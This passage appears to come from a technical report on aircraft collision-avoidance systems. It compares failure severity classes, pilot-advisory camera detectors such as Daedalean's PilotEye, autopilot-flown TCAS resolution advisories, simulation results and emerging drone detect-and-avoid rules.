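The calculation assumes that each fault stays hidden for one hour. If it stays hidden for ten, the chance of at least one encounter in terminal airspace rises to about 63%, and the combined rate rises from 1 to about 6 in 100,000. En route, the combined rate rises almost tenfold, to about 5 in 10 million. If faults stayed hidden long enough, nearly every one would coincide with an encounter, and the combined rate would approach the fault rate.

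It also assumes that faults and encounters are independent, which is not always true. EASA requires TCAS II to take its altitude from the same source as the transponder and the cockpit altitude displays. If that source reads 1,000 feet too high, the crew will fly 1,000 feet too low, possibly at another aircraft's level. TCAS II will use the same wrong altitude, calculate that the two aircraft are safely apart, and issue no RA for an encounter that the fault itself created.

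EASA's limit may already include the chance of an encounter, because it concerns failure to provide an RA "when required", and an RA is required only when a threat is present. Multiplying the limit by the encounter rate would then count the encounter twice. On this reading, a hidden fault could occur once in 1,000 hours in terminal airspace or once in 500 hours en route, and the hazardous combination could occur at the full limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. This would explain why the limit depends on the airspace, since a computer is no more likely to break down near an airport than in cruise. But the limit for false RAs varies in the same way even though a false RA does not need an encounter, which weakens this explanation.

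### Informing a pilot and commanding one

An RA leaves the crew little time for judgement. According to the FAA, it comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, so a crew that spent ten seconds checking it might have only five left to manoeuvre. EASA's 2023 proposal assumes that pilots respond to a first RA within 5 seconds and to a reversal, such as a change from climb to descend, within 2.5 seconds.

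The cockpit display is a poor means of checking. The FAA accepts bearing errors of up to 15 degrees for displayed traffic, and larger errors behind the aircraft. At three nautical miles, a 15-degree error puts the symbol about 0.8 nautical miles to one side of the traffic's true position, so the pilot may search the wrong part of the sky. Hesitation is also dangerous. EASA wants flight manuals to warn crews that vertical separation may shrink if one aircraft does not comply with its RA.

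A pilot trained to obey an RA at once therefore filters out few errors, mostly those that other equipment can reveal. Wind shear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS II, and EASA wants manuals to remind crews to respect stall warnings during the manoeuvre. A pilot in cloud has no comparable warning that "climb" should have been "descend". The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (1993), an earlier version of the guidance, defines an incorrect RA as one that commands a manoeuvre "which reduces separation to the threat". A pilot who obeys it flies towards the other aircraft and may turn a near miss into a collision. A missing RA leaves the crew without help but does not make them manoeuvre.

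The system also has to convey its command to the pilot correctly. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rockwell Collins, Inc. Flight Display System Application* (2019) restricted the use of TCAS on aeroplanes with certain cockpit displays, because the display and the spoken alert could conflict during a resolution advisory (RA), leaving the pilot only seconds to choose between two instructions. It required a revised flight manual and a placard on each primary flight display.

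Traffic advisories (TAs) carry less risk than resolution advisories (RAs) because they do not command a manoeuvre. Eurocopter had proposed separate failure conditions for the two, but EASA considered this unnecessary, since crews should not take avoiding action on a TA alone. That argument does not extend to the camera detector, because a pilot who sees a glider marked on the display and has no RA to follow may well decide to turn.

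Failures of the camera display and of TCAS II fall into the same classes, even though the pilots' situations differ. The pilot with the camera display has more freedom to reject a wrong track, which should make a failure less serious, but less help from air traffic control, which should make it more serious. These effects may roughly cancel out.

The TCAS II failure classes cannot be applied unchanged to an automatic response, because both the FAA and EASA limits were written for a crew that flies the manoeuvre by hand. The FAA's 2017 guidance does not cover integration with the flight guidance system, and EASA told Eurocopter that it would cover resolution advisories flown by the autopilot in a separate document.

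### Detect and avoid with a remote pilot

A remote pilot can decide on a manoeuvre but cannot look out of the window for other aircraft. *UAS Surveillance Criticality* (Allen, Arnold and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-funded study by six universities, examined how failures of surveillance equipment affect uncrewed aircraft with remote pilots. The study assumed that an air-to-air radar replaced the pilot's lookout and that the aircraft's other equipment met the standards for crewed aircraft. It used fault trees, hazard analysis and simulations to assess encounters in different classes of airspace, with different equipment on the two aircraft.

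The researchers rated transponder failures as high risk in every airspace and with every combination of equipment. Air traffic control reduced the danger where it was available, but some cases remained high risk. The researchers found the risk from ADS-B, the radio broadcast of an aircraft's satellite position, acceptable in airspace classes A to C, where controllers closely manage traffic. They concluded that developers would need to build ADS-B equipment to a higher assurance level for the other classes, where the aircraft may meet visual flights and traffic without a transponder.

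Allen and colleagues based risk on both the severity and the likelihood of the outcome, so "high risk" is not a severity class. A rare hazardous failure can carry less risk than a common major one. Their result still shows how much a remote pilot depends on the transponder. If it stops replying, TCAS on other aircraft cannot detect the uncrewed aircraft, and controllers may no longer see its altitude, so one fault weakens several layers of protection.

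The European transponder standard uses milder classifications. In EASA's *CS-ETSO — Amendment 18* (2025), a transponder replying so rarely that an RA could be missing is a major failure, while an indicated loss is minor. EASA's 2023 proposal, however, rates the missing RA itself as hazardous. The transponder standard classifies the equipment, whereas the hazard assessment considers the effect on the whole aircraft. A developer who copied the equipment class into the assessment of an uncrewed aircraft could therefore underestimate the danger.

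Newer standards for uncrewed aircraft also allow for slower responses. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports two updated US standards, one for DAA systems and one for their radars. For one class of radar that supports ACAS Xu, the FAA's *TSO-C212a* normally assumes a delay of 10 seconds before the aircraft begins to manoeuvre, twice the time EASA gives an airline crew. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 320 knots close about 2,700 feet (820 metres) in those five extra seconds.

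### Severity measured by lost separation

Engineers who study DAA often measure severity by how close two aircraft come, whatever the cause. Pilots must stay "well clear" of other aircraft, but the US rule leaves the distance to their judgement. A computer needs numbers. Carreño (2020), in *Evaluation, Analysis and Results of the DANTi Flight Test Data*, a report for NASA on a traffic display for light aircraft, uses a definition from RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when all three of these conditions hold:

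- The modified time to closest approach is 35 seconds or less.
- The projected horizontal miss distance is 4,000 feet or less.
- The vertical distance is 450 feet or less.

For two aircraft closing at speed *v* and separated horizontally by a distance *r* of more than 4,000 feet, the modified time is (*r*² − 4,000²) / (*r* × *v*), with distances in feet and speed in feet per second. Within 4,000 feet it is zero. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude, each at 160 knots, lose well clear about 3.2 nautical miles apart, some 36 seconds before they would meet. Losing well clear is therefore far from a collision. The RTCA measure grades the severity of the loss by combining horizontal proximity, projected miss distance and vertical distance. Carreño maps the result onto the severity classes in the FAA's safety management system.

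In a functional hazard assessment, analysts start from a fault and judge how severe its consequences could be. The separation measure instead records the outcome of an encounter, which can be poor even when nothing has broken. Carreño simulated encounters in which a virtual pilot followed the system's guidance after an average delay of five seconds, with and without wind. Such a test can show the effect of a slow pilot or a badly timed recommendation, which a hazard assessment reduces to a judgement about whether the crew will cope.

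The result also depends on where engineers set the boundary. Carreño describes flight tests that used horizontal thresholds of 4,000 and 1,200 feet. Two aircraft that pass 2,000 feet apart at the same altitude lose well clear only under the larger threshold. Engineers can use this measure to compare pilot advisory with full autonomy only if both use the same boundary and face the same encounters.

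Even then it would miss one of the worst failures of an autonomous aircraft. A false track could make the flight computer fly the aircraft into the ground without ever coming near other traffic. The aircraft's separation record would be perfect, although Cima and colleagues rate this failure as catastrophic.

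## The case for leaving the decision to the pilot

A false track that sends an autonomous aircraft into the ground may do no harm when the system only advises a pilot, because the pilot can see the ground and decline to descend. Supporters of pilot advisory argue more generally that a pilot and a camera-based detector make different mistakes, so an aircraft is safer when both look for traffic and the pilot decides what to do.

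### A second observer

In a June 2025 interview with Aerospace Testing International (*Sylvain Alarie, vice president of engineering, Daedalean*), Alarie argued for leaving the decision to the pilot. A helicopter pilot at low altitude is busy and under stress, while the detector scans the sky six times a second without tiring. Once the detector alerts the pilot to an aircraft, the pilot can look out of the window to confirm it is there, and the pilot remains responsible.

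*Daedalean PilotEye*, a magazine feature from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), presents the same idea to private pilots. It describes a glider that broadcasts no signal and descends through the path of a light aircraft. The camera detects the glider early enough for the pilot to think and turn without an abrupt manoeuvre. The feature favours the product and relies heavily on Daedalean's chief executive, so it is weak evidence of what pilots in general want.

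The pilot also has information that a camera cannot supply. If a controller has told the pilot to follow a slower aircraft to the runway, the pilot knows the traffic ahead is expected. In a narrow valley, the pilot knows which side has room to turn. Engineers could give a flight computer terrain maps and a data link for clearances, but they would have to show that these were correct and complete.

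A second observer adds less when the two tend to miss the same aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 5% of threats and a pilot without it misses 50%. If the misses are independent, neither observer sees 2.5% of threats. Now suppose that one encounter in ten happens in haze, where the detector misses 41% of threats and the pilot 95%, and that in clear air they miss 1% and 45%. The averages are still 5% and 50%, but even if the misses are independent within each condition, neither observer sees 4.3% of threats, little better than the detector alone.

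Haze and glare affect both the camera and the pilot's eye, since both use visible light. AOPA reports that the detector tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls. The pilot helps more when the network fails for a reason that doesn't impair the pilot's sight, such as an unfamiliar aircraft shape in a clear sky.

A pilot can catch a false alert more easily than a missed detection, because checking an alert only requires looking where the display points. When the system misses an aircraft, the display is empty, and the pilot will find the aircraft only by scanning without a prompt.

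A pilot also needs time to check a detection. Aerospace Testing International reported in May 2023 that PilotEye, which Daedalean was developing with the US avionics company Avidyne, could detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles (3.2 km) and a small drone at a few hundred yards. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each would cover the 2 miles in about 26 seconds, enough for a pilot to look, decide and turn. A pilot flying at 120 knots would reach a hovering drone 300 yards away in four to five seconds. EASA allows an airline pilot five seconds just to respond to a first resolution advisory, so the pilot could hardly check the detection before reaching the drone.

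### When the detector is lost

A pilot who loses the detector can still look out for traffic, as pilots did before it existed. This is why Cima and colleagues could classify the loss of the detector as minor when it is indicated to the pilot. AOPA similarly describes PilotEye as a backup to existing traffic equipment.

The argument is weaker when the detector shares a display with that equipment. Cima and colleagues assumed that camera tracks and TCAS traffic would have different symbols. But Alarie explained that Ailumina Vista, Daedalean's version for helicopters, matches camera detections with radio signals from other aircraft and combines them into a single output, with a special icon once the camera has confirmed an aircraft.

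The icon helps the pilot judge how far to trust a track, but the software could match a radio signal to the wrong aircraft. If a glider and an aircraft with a transponder lie in nearly the same direction, the software might attach the transponder's signal to the glider and draw one symbol at the glider's position. The display would then omit an aircraft that the crew's old display had shown correctly. A fault in a merged display can therefore leave the crew worse off than having no detector.

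### From advice to control

Developers also have a practical reason to start with advisory systems. Alarie said that the authorities would have turned Daedalean away if it had begun with a fully autonomous system. The company wanted a "not too ambitious" first product so that regulators could become comfortable with the technology and pilots could learn to trust it. Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's co-founder, told Aviation Today (2021) that such products should not be dismissed as trivial, because they "carry actual safety risks" and approving one would be a real advance.

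Regulators have planned in a similar order. Cima and colleagues describe an EASA programme that begins with guidelines, turns them into rules, and only later adapts them for fully autonomous operations. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to cover runway-overrun alerts, with traffic detection next.

A milder severity class should make the first product cheaper to develop, but the saving depends on the aircraft. On aeroplanes over 6,000 pounds, a hazardous rating instead of a catastrophic one lowers the FAA's assurance level by one step. On the lighter aircraft that PilotEye is intended for first, the same change allows a failure rate ten times higher but leaves the level at C. The developer still avoids building and certifying the software that chooses a manoeuvre and the connection through which the system would fly it.

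Daedalean's *Situational Awareness for Co-piloting and Autonomous Flight Control* (2022) sets out three stages:

1. The system shows traffic and other hazards on existing cockpit displays, and the pilot decides.
2. The system selects what the pilot needs to know, recommends manoeuvres and communicates by voice. It also monitors the pilot, possibly including eye movements.
3. The system's output goes directly to the flight controls, and the crew, who may be on the ground, only supervise.

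The pilot already becomes a less independent observer in the second stage, because the system filters the information and a pilot who sees only what it selects cannot easily notice what it has left out. Daedalean proposes eye tracking as a way to manage the pilot's attention, but it could also partly compensate for this loss of independence if it revealed that a pilot had stopped scanning the sky.

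Daedalean expects regulators to require several years and thousands of flight hours of experience before they consider the third stage. It believes that they could then approve the same hardware and software for the new role. Thousands of hours would reveal common problems, such as birds that set off alerts or lenses that collect dirt, but would provide little evidence about rare failures. If a detector flew 5,000 hours without a particular failure, engineers could be 95% confident only that the failure happens less often than about once in 1,700 hours. To support a limit of one failure in 10 million hours with the same confidence, they would need about 30 million hours without a failure, or 30 years of flying by 1,000 aircraft at 1,000 hours a year each.

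Flight hours are also of limited use if nobody records what the detector missed. A pilot who never saw an aircraft cannot report that the system failed to show it. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that the company did not yet use data from customers' flights to improve the system but might consider it. Gouverneur also expected to update the network periodically. Each update could change which aircraft the network misses, so hours flown with an older version would be weaker evidence of how the new one performs.

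Alarie compared the route to the history of fly-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Early designs kept a mechanical backup, which manufacturers dropped once they trusted the electronics. Reliable electronics did not weaken that backup, but a reliable detector may lead pilots to look outside less. Years of good service with a pilot on board could therefore make the detector seem safer while the pilot becomes a worse backup.

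If the pilot is valuable because they make different mistakes from the camera, a good service record does not justify removing the pilot unless another observer that also fails differently from the camera takes over. Daedalean proposes adding radar partly because radar and cameras fail in different ways, but in 2022 it found no radar unit on the market that met all its requirements for performance, size, cost and certification.

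### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

PilotEye is for fixed-wing aircraft. Its three cameras together cover 220 degrees, and it can send traffic data to any standard traffic display. The pilot can zoom in on a detected aircraft on an iPad. Cima and colleagues assumed that pictures will not affect avoidance decisions, but this feature makes that harder to assume. Avidyne planned to connect the system to an autopilot later.

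Ailumina Vista uses a camera pod on a standard helicopter mount and shows the pilot where traffic is, which way it is moving and roughly how large it is. Daedalean kept the display simple to avoid distracting the pilot. The system also detects drones, paragliders, balloons and birds, according to AIN's *Daedalean's AI and Sensor Tech Set to Boost Aircraft Situational Awareness*.

The developers sought supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to existing aircraft designs, for PilotEye and Ailumina Vista. Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, a timeline on the company's website, dates the first application for traffic detection to December 2021. The FAA and EASA examined PilotEye together, and Daedalean later applied to EASA for approval of Ailumina Vista on small helicopters. Both products were to meet assurance level C.

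The expected approval date kept moving. In 2022 Daedalean planned to launch PilotEye in 2023. In May 2023 Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that he still hoped for certification that year, but warned that the system's novelty put the date at risk. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* then gave the end of 2024 or early 2025. By mid-2025 the target for both products was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, an article that Daedalean sponsored.

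At that point the regulators had completed two of four audits, the first covering the plans and the second covering the requirements and design. For the third, Daedalean had to show about three-quarters of its verification work. As of early December 2026, neither Daedalean nor Avidyne appears to have announced the approval or cancellation of either product.

Destinus (2026), a European maker of drones and missiles, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). Destinus promised to continue the civil work and speed up military uses, and it put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. In its announcement, it called Daedalean's technology "certified" but named no approved product. In October 2026 Destinus bought a radar software company. Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* attributes the purchase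 to a drive to control its supply chain. The purchase might help Daedalean add radar to its detector, but Destinus does not appear to have tied it to a civil product.

The staged route needs experience from civil aviation, which has therefore been slow to arrive. Future Transport News' *Brazilian Helicopter Operator Helisul Becomes the First in the World* reported that Helisul had chosen PilotEye for its helicopters, but the product was uncertified, so the choice did not put it into service. Alarie said in 2025 that the first customer was military and that civil buyers were waiting to see whether EASA would block the system. Alarie expected later approvals to be quicker, because Daedalean could reuse much of the work and the regulators would know what they wanted. The delay shows that a pilot's presence did not make approval easy, though it does not show that full autonomy would have been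 quicker.

### The assumptions behind the milder class

Critics can object that the milder failure classification comes from Cima and colleagues' assumptions about the crew, not from the detector. One assumption is that pilots will stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system. Daedalean's publicity makes this harder to accept, because a pilot who believes it has less reason to keep scanning. Alarie credits the detector with "superhuman performance", and a supplier listing on SourceHere calls Ailumina Vista "more attentive and reliable than human vision".

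Supporters can answer with failure warnings, flight-manual procedures and training. Warnings and procedures are a good answer for failures that the system reports. Of the three, only training can address unindicated failures, by teaching pilots to keep looking even when the display is empty. Experiments are needed to test whether pilots actually do so.

Daedalean has begun some of this work. Alarie described trials in which outside pilots received basic training, flew increasingly difficult scenarios in a full Robinson R44 helicopter cabin surrounded by a screen, and rated the system. Such trials can show whether the display distracts pilots or helps them find traffic. They are less suited to showing whether pilots look outside less after months of use, because the participants are new to the system and know someone is watching them. EASA must also make its own assessment.

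Supporters might also concede that pilots with a detector will look outside less, but argue that it is still worth having. In the earlier example, the detector misses 5% of threats and the pilot misses half. Suppose pilots with the detector relax and miss 80% on their own. If the misses are independent, pilot and detector together miss only 4%, compared with 50% for a pilot without the detector. On these figures, the detector would do more good than harm unless, more than about 60% of the time, it was out of action without the pilot knowing. The FAA accepts a similar trade when it relaxes the limits for light aircraft so that more owners can afford safety equipment.

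This is a good argument for installing the detector, but it doesn't justify the milder class, because a functional hazard assessment classifies the failure, not the average benefit. When the detector silently fails in this example, the crew misses 80% of threats instead of 50%, which leaves them worse off than they would be without it. A developer could accept the more severe class for an unindicated loss with a threat present, and on light aircraft this would not raise the assurance level. But the failure would have to be ten times rarer. The rule against single failures would probably also apply, and that rule is difficult to meet if one computer runs both the detector and its warning.

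## The case for an automatic manoeuvre

A functional hazard assessment does not count collisions that happen when the system works but the pilot ignores it, responds late or flies the wrong way. Supporters of an automatic manoeuvre regard the pilot's response as the most common weak point in collision avoidance today. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an Airbus article for airlines, cites a EUROCONTROL study in which crews responded correctly to only 58.7% of RAs. If an autopilot flew the manoeuvre instead, some failures might deserve a more severe class because no pilot would decide whether to follow the command, but the total number of collisions could still fall.

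### How the Airbus autopilot flies an RA

Airbus calls its function AP/FD TCAS, after the autopilot and the flight director. The flight director shows command bars on the pilot's main display, and a pilot who keeps them centred flies the manoeuvre the computer has calculated. Paule Botargues, who led the function's development, explained the reasons for it in HindSight (2008), a EUROCONTROL safety magazine. Under the ordinary procedure, a pilot who receives an RA switches off both the autopilot and the flight director, then adjusts the pitch by hand until the vertical speed needle moves from the red zone into the green. Pilots seldom fly this way, and the alert causes surprise and stress. Botargues blamed this combination for reactions that were late, excessive or opposite to the RA, some of which had injured people in the cabin.

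With AP/FD TCAS and the autopilot on, an encounter runs as follows:

1. TCAS issues a traffic advisory (TA), and the autopilot's TCAS mode arms. The pilot checks that the automatic throttle is on.
2. TCAS issues an RA, and the mode engages. The autopilot climbs or descends at 200 feet per minute more than the RA requires, or levels off if that is the command. It normally leaves the aircraft's heading alone.
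3. The crew watches the needle move into the green zone and can tell air traffic control about the manoeuvre.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the conflict, the autopilot returns at about 1,000 feet per minute towards the altitude selected before the alert. The pilot adjusts this if the controller wants something else.

Some RAs only forbid certain vertical speeds. If the aircraft's current vertical speed is allowed, the autopilot holds it and still levels off at any altitude the aircraft was already approaching. If the autopilot is off when the RA comes, the command bars appear and the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, which is pilot advisory with better guidance. If the mode does not engage, the crew goes back to the ordinary procedure, so Airbus wants airlines to train crews in both the mode and that procedure.

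According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, a 2022 article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the autopilot begins the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g. Every A350 and A380 has the function, but in September 2021 only 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family had it enabled. Airbus found that some of the others had the necessary equipment and only needed the function activated.

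### How the crew stays in authority

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European body for air traffic management research, wanted other manufacturers to be able to offer the same function. Its *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, to which Airbus and the French air navigation service contributed, lists safety and performance requirements for the function. The crew must be able to disengage the automatic manoeuvre while it is under way.

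The crew must not be able to block the automatic response in advance, except by switching TCAS to a setting that gives TAs only. This exception exists because two aircraft with TCAS coordinate their RAs. If one crew leaves RAs switched on but intends to ignore them, the other aircraft's computer may base its own RA on a manoeuvre that the first aircraft never makes. If the first crew selects TAs only, the other computer calculates an RA that doesn't depend on the first aircraft manoeuvring.

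When commanded to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the autopilot aims for 1,700. The extra 200 feet per minute is for the crew, because in Airbus's trials a needle resting on the edge of the green zone sometimes misled pilots about whether the aircraft was complying. The autopilot adds no margin when the command is to level off. Botargues gave the margin as 100 feet per minute in 2008, so Airbus appears to have doubled it.

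The crew must also get an obvious indication if the function becomes unavailable before an RA, and an alert if it stops working during one. A crew that loses the automatic response still has ordinary TCAS II and therefore knows it must fly the manoeuvre by hand. If the autopilot flies the wrong way in response to a correct RA, the needle stays in the red zone and the crew can take over, but has only seconds to do so.

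An incorrect RA is harder to catch because the coloured zones come from the same wrong command, so the needle sits in the green zone while the aircraft flies towards the threat. A crew flying by hand would also miss most of these errors, so the autopilot removes little checking. On this reasoning, automating TCAS II should raise the severity of its failures less than automating the camera detector would, because a pilot with a camera display can reject a false track. EUROCAE, the European avionics standards body, has published a specification for the coupled system.

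### The 2011 SESAR simulation

In 2011, French researchers working for SESAR used simulations to estimate how much automatic responses would reduce the risk of collision. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* gives the results. The researchers combined a statistical model of encounters in European airspace with models of pilot response and altimeter error. They ran the encounters with manual responses and then with an autopilot, varying its delay from 3 to 7 seconds and its acceleration from 0.15 to 0.30 g.

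The researchers assumed that 20% of crews flying manually do not respond to an RA (30% below about 5,000 feet and 10% above) and that the rest respond as TCAS II expects. For aircraft with the automatic function, they modelled two cases, one in which every crew lets the autopilot fly the RA and one in which the crews who would have ignored the RA disengage the autopilot. With manual response, the risk ratio was 32.3%, so the collision risk was about a third of what it would be without TCAS. The table gives the risk ratios for an autopilot that accelerates at 0.25 g.

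| Autopilot delay | All aircraft equipped, all crews comply | All equipped, same crews refuse | Half equipped, all their crews comply | Half equipped, same crews refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 11.6% | 30.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% |
| 4 seconds | 12.5% | 30.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| 5 seconds | 15.5% | 33.0% | 22.6% | 32.0% |
| 7 seconds | 22.9% | 38.6% | 27.0% | 35.1% |

With every aircraft equipped and a delay of 4 seconds, the autopilot's quicker and more exact flying lowers the risk ratio by only 1.4 percentage points if the same crews still refuse to comply. Full compliance lowers it by another 18.4 points, so compliance accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gain. Replacing the ideal manual responses with the uneven ones seen in real operations also made little difference, raising the risk ratio only from 32.3% to 33.2%.

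Even a 7-second autopilot that every crew leaves alone gives a lower risk than prompt manual flying with one crew in five not responding. With the refusals, the same autopilot is worse than manual flying, and a 5-second autopilot is also slightly worse when every aircraft has one. TCAS II also allows a pilot 5 seconds to respond, but only 2.5 seconds for reversals and strengthened commands, whereas the simulated autopilot took its full delay for every command.

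SESAR derived its minimum performance from these results: a delay of at most 3 seconds with an acceleration of at least 0.15 g, 4 seconds with 0.20 g, or 5 seconds with 0.30 g. The slowest response in the range SKYbrary gives for the Airbus function is 5 seconds and 0.15 g, which would fall short if both values occurred in the same manoeuvre. In setting these minimums, SESAR cautiously assumed that automation would not lead more crews to comply.

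An automatic manoeuvre should improve compliance, because a crew flying manually can fail to comply by doing nothing, while a crew with the autopilot engaged has to switch it off. This should help most when a pilot is startled or confused, and less when a pilot sees the other aircraft and decides that the RA is unnecessary. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. Crews may have flown some of the other 9% correctly by hand. Even if they had ignored all of them, linear interpolation between the simulation's two results for a 4-second delay would give a risk ratio of about 21%, well below the manual figure.

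Airbus, which had an interest in the outcome, was among the organisations that approved the simulation report. None of the models represents a broken autopilot, so the results show only what an automatic response achieves when it works.

The researchers also tested a more ambitious design, in which TCAS waits 3 seconds longer before issuing an RA because the autopilot needs only 2 seconds to respond. This still cut the risk ratio by about 60% and avoided some RAs between aircraft that were about to level off safely 1,000 feet apart. In one rare type of encounter, however, the later RA sent one aircraft climbing through the other's altitude, and the vertical gap shrank from 1,200 feet to 50. The design also makes the pilot a weaker backup, because if the autopilot does not engage, the crew must fly the manoeuvre by hand with 3 seconds less warning than it gets today.

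### Collisions prevented and failures added

A rough calculation shows that a single new catastrophic failure condition could cancel the gain from automatic response. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transport aircraft at one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, or about 1.5 per billion hours. If this is the rate with manual responses, and automatic response cuts it in the same proportion as in the simulation (from 32.3 to 12.5), it falls to about 0.6 per billion hours, a reduction of 0.9. A new catastrophic failure condition occurring exactly at its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would add one accident per billion hours, slightly more than that reduction.

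On airliners, the argument holds only if the automatic function's worst failures are much rarer than the limit allows, or if crews can usually stop them from becoming catastrophic. The override is therefore part of the safety case, and the simulation cannot justify removing the pilot as well.

General aviation has more to gain, since Katz and colleagues put its rate at one mid-air collision in 4 million hours, or 250 per billion. But the FAA's catastrophic limit for the lightest aeroplanes, 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, would allow a single failure condition to cause 1,000 accidents per billion hours, four times the collision rate. Meeting the limit would therefore not show that an automatic manoeuvre makes a light aircraft safer. The developer would need to compare the expected failures with the collisions prevented. An unneeded manoeuvre can also do harm without a collision. The international pilots'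 federation, IFALPA, has had a formal position on automatic systems since its *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014).

### Helicopter pilots with ACAS Xr

NASA researchers Smith, Rorie and colleagues compared manual and automatic responses in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, using 12 helicopter pilots in a simulator of an electric vertical take-off aircraft. ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters and similar aircraft, can command a turn, a climb or descent, or both together.

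Each pilot flew ten encounters in each of three conditions. In the first, the pilot flew the RAs by hand. In the second, the aircraft flew them automatically and then returned to its course, and the pilot could override it by moving the control stick. In these two conditions, the pilots were told to ignore the earlier, milder alerts and wait for the RA. In the third, they responded by hand to those earlier alerts as well.

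Automation made little difference to the results. The automatic system began to manoeuvre within 1 second of an RA, but the pilots took only about 2 seconds on average. No encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Pilots went against the RA in eight encounters with manual response and nine with automatic response. They rated their workload as low in both, and seven of the 12 preferred automatic response.

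These results are consistent with the SESAR simulation, in which speed and precision added little. They do not show whether automation helps crews who would otherwise not respond, because these pilots knew an RA was coming and had been told to obey it unless doing so was unsafe. Smith and colleagues say the response times were probably the fastest that anyone could reasonably expect. The simulator had no wind, background traffic or sensor errors, and the pilots could not see the other aircraft through the window. With 120 encounters in each condition, the study was also too small to detect a difference between two low collision rates.

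Pilots disengaged the automatic avoidance manoeuvre in eight of the 120 encounters, most often because it was taking them too close to the ground; the version of ACAS Xr in the test had no terrain data. They disengaged the automatic return to course in 14 encounters, typically because the autopilot was about to complete a full circle and turn back towards the aircraft it had just avoided. Under full autonomy, nobody could have stopped either manoeuvre. Terrain data would address the first problem, but the second arose from simple logic that the researchers had added, and a developer might not think to test for it.

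The earlier alerts helped more than automation did. When pilots could act on them, 97 of the 120 encounters never reached an RA. The aircraft lost well clear in nine encounters, compared with 65 when pilots waited for the RA and flew it by hand, and 68 when the system flew it. The comparison is approximate because the encounters differed between the conditions, but it suggests that a pilot who acts a minute sooner prevents more losses of well clear than an automatic manoeuvre in the last half-minute.

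### When the control link is lost

A remote pilot receives alerts and sends commands over a radio link. If the link fails, an aircraft that relies on the pilot to avoid traffic can no longer do so, even if its sensors and computer still work. An automatic response lets the aircraft avoid traffic without the link. But the pilot cannot override the manoeuvre, so the aircraft is in effect fully autonomous until the link returns. Engineers would have to classify failures in that period as failures of a fully autonomous system.

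Suppose the link is down for one flight hour in 1,000 and a threat appears once in 100 hours, so that the two coincide about once in 100,000 hours. Cima and colleagues rated an indicated loss of detection with a threat present as hazardous for their autonomous aircraft. If engineers gave the same class to a lost link without automatic avoidance, the usual limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would allow the combination only once in 10 million hours. An automatic manoeuvre that dealt with 99 threats in 100 would meet that limit. A developer could also confine the automatic function to periods without a link, so that a false track could cause a manoeuvre during only a thousandth of the aircraft's flying time.

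ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, provides two stages of protection. About 90 seconds before the closest approach, it shows the remote pilot which headings and vertical speeds to avoid. At about 30 seconds, it issues an RA. ACAS X can use radar and cameras as well as transponder signals, so it can also detect aircraft that send no transponder signal. The US performance standard assumes that a pilot responds to the first stage manually, but it lets manufacturers automate the response to the RA. When the link is down, ACAS Xu can therefore provide only the second stage, and only on aircraft with the automated response.

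Remote pilots' slower responses are a less convincing reason to automate the RA. In an earlier NASA simulation with ACAS Xu, remote pilots began to follow RAs less than a second later than the helicopter pilots, and they complied with about 95% of them. They were nearly 14 seconds slower to act on the first-stage guidance, because they used a mouse and keyboard and had to ask air traffic control before leaving their route. Automating only the RA would not shorten that delay.

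### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 require

In Europe, an airline can meet the 2025 requirement to carry TCAS II or ACAS Xa with equipment that relies on the crew to fly resolution advisories by hand. EASA's specifications for trustworthy AI, which would be relevant to a neural-network detector in an autonomous aircraft, are still proposals.

The United States is closer to requiring automatic avoidance, but only for drones. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

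The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying no higher than 400 feet above the ground. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, these drones would automatically detect and avoid "cooperating" aircraft, which broadcast their position. Operators would need procedures for a lost communications link. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot's certificate. Manufacturers would show that the drones meet industry standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates, so the severity classes and probability limits for crewed aircraft would not automatically apply.

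The coordinator would give high-level commands through an automated system. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and operators object that this effectively rules out direct manual control and removes human intervention as a safety backstop. The coordinator could intervene but could not take the controls as an airline pilot can, so the role falls between automatic response and full autonomy.

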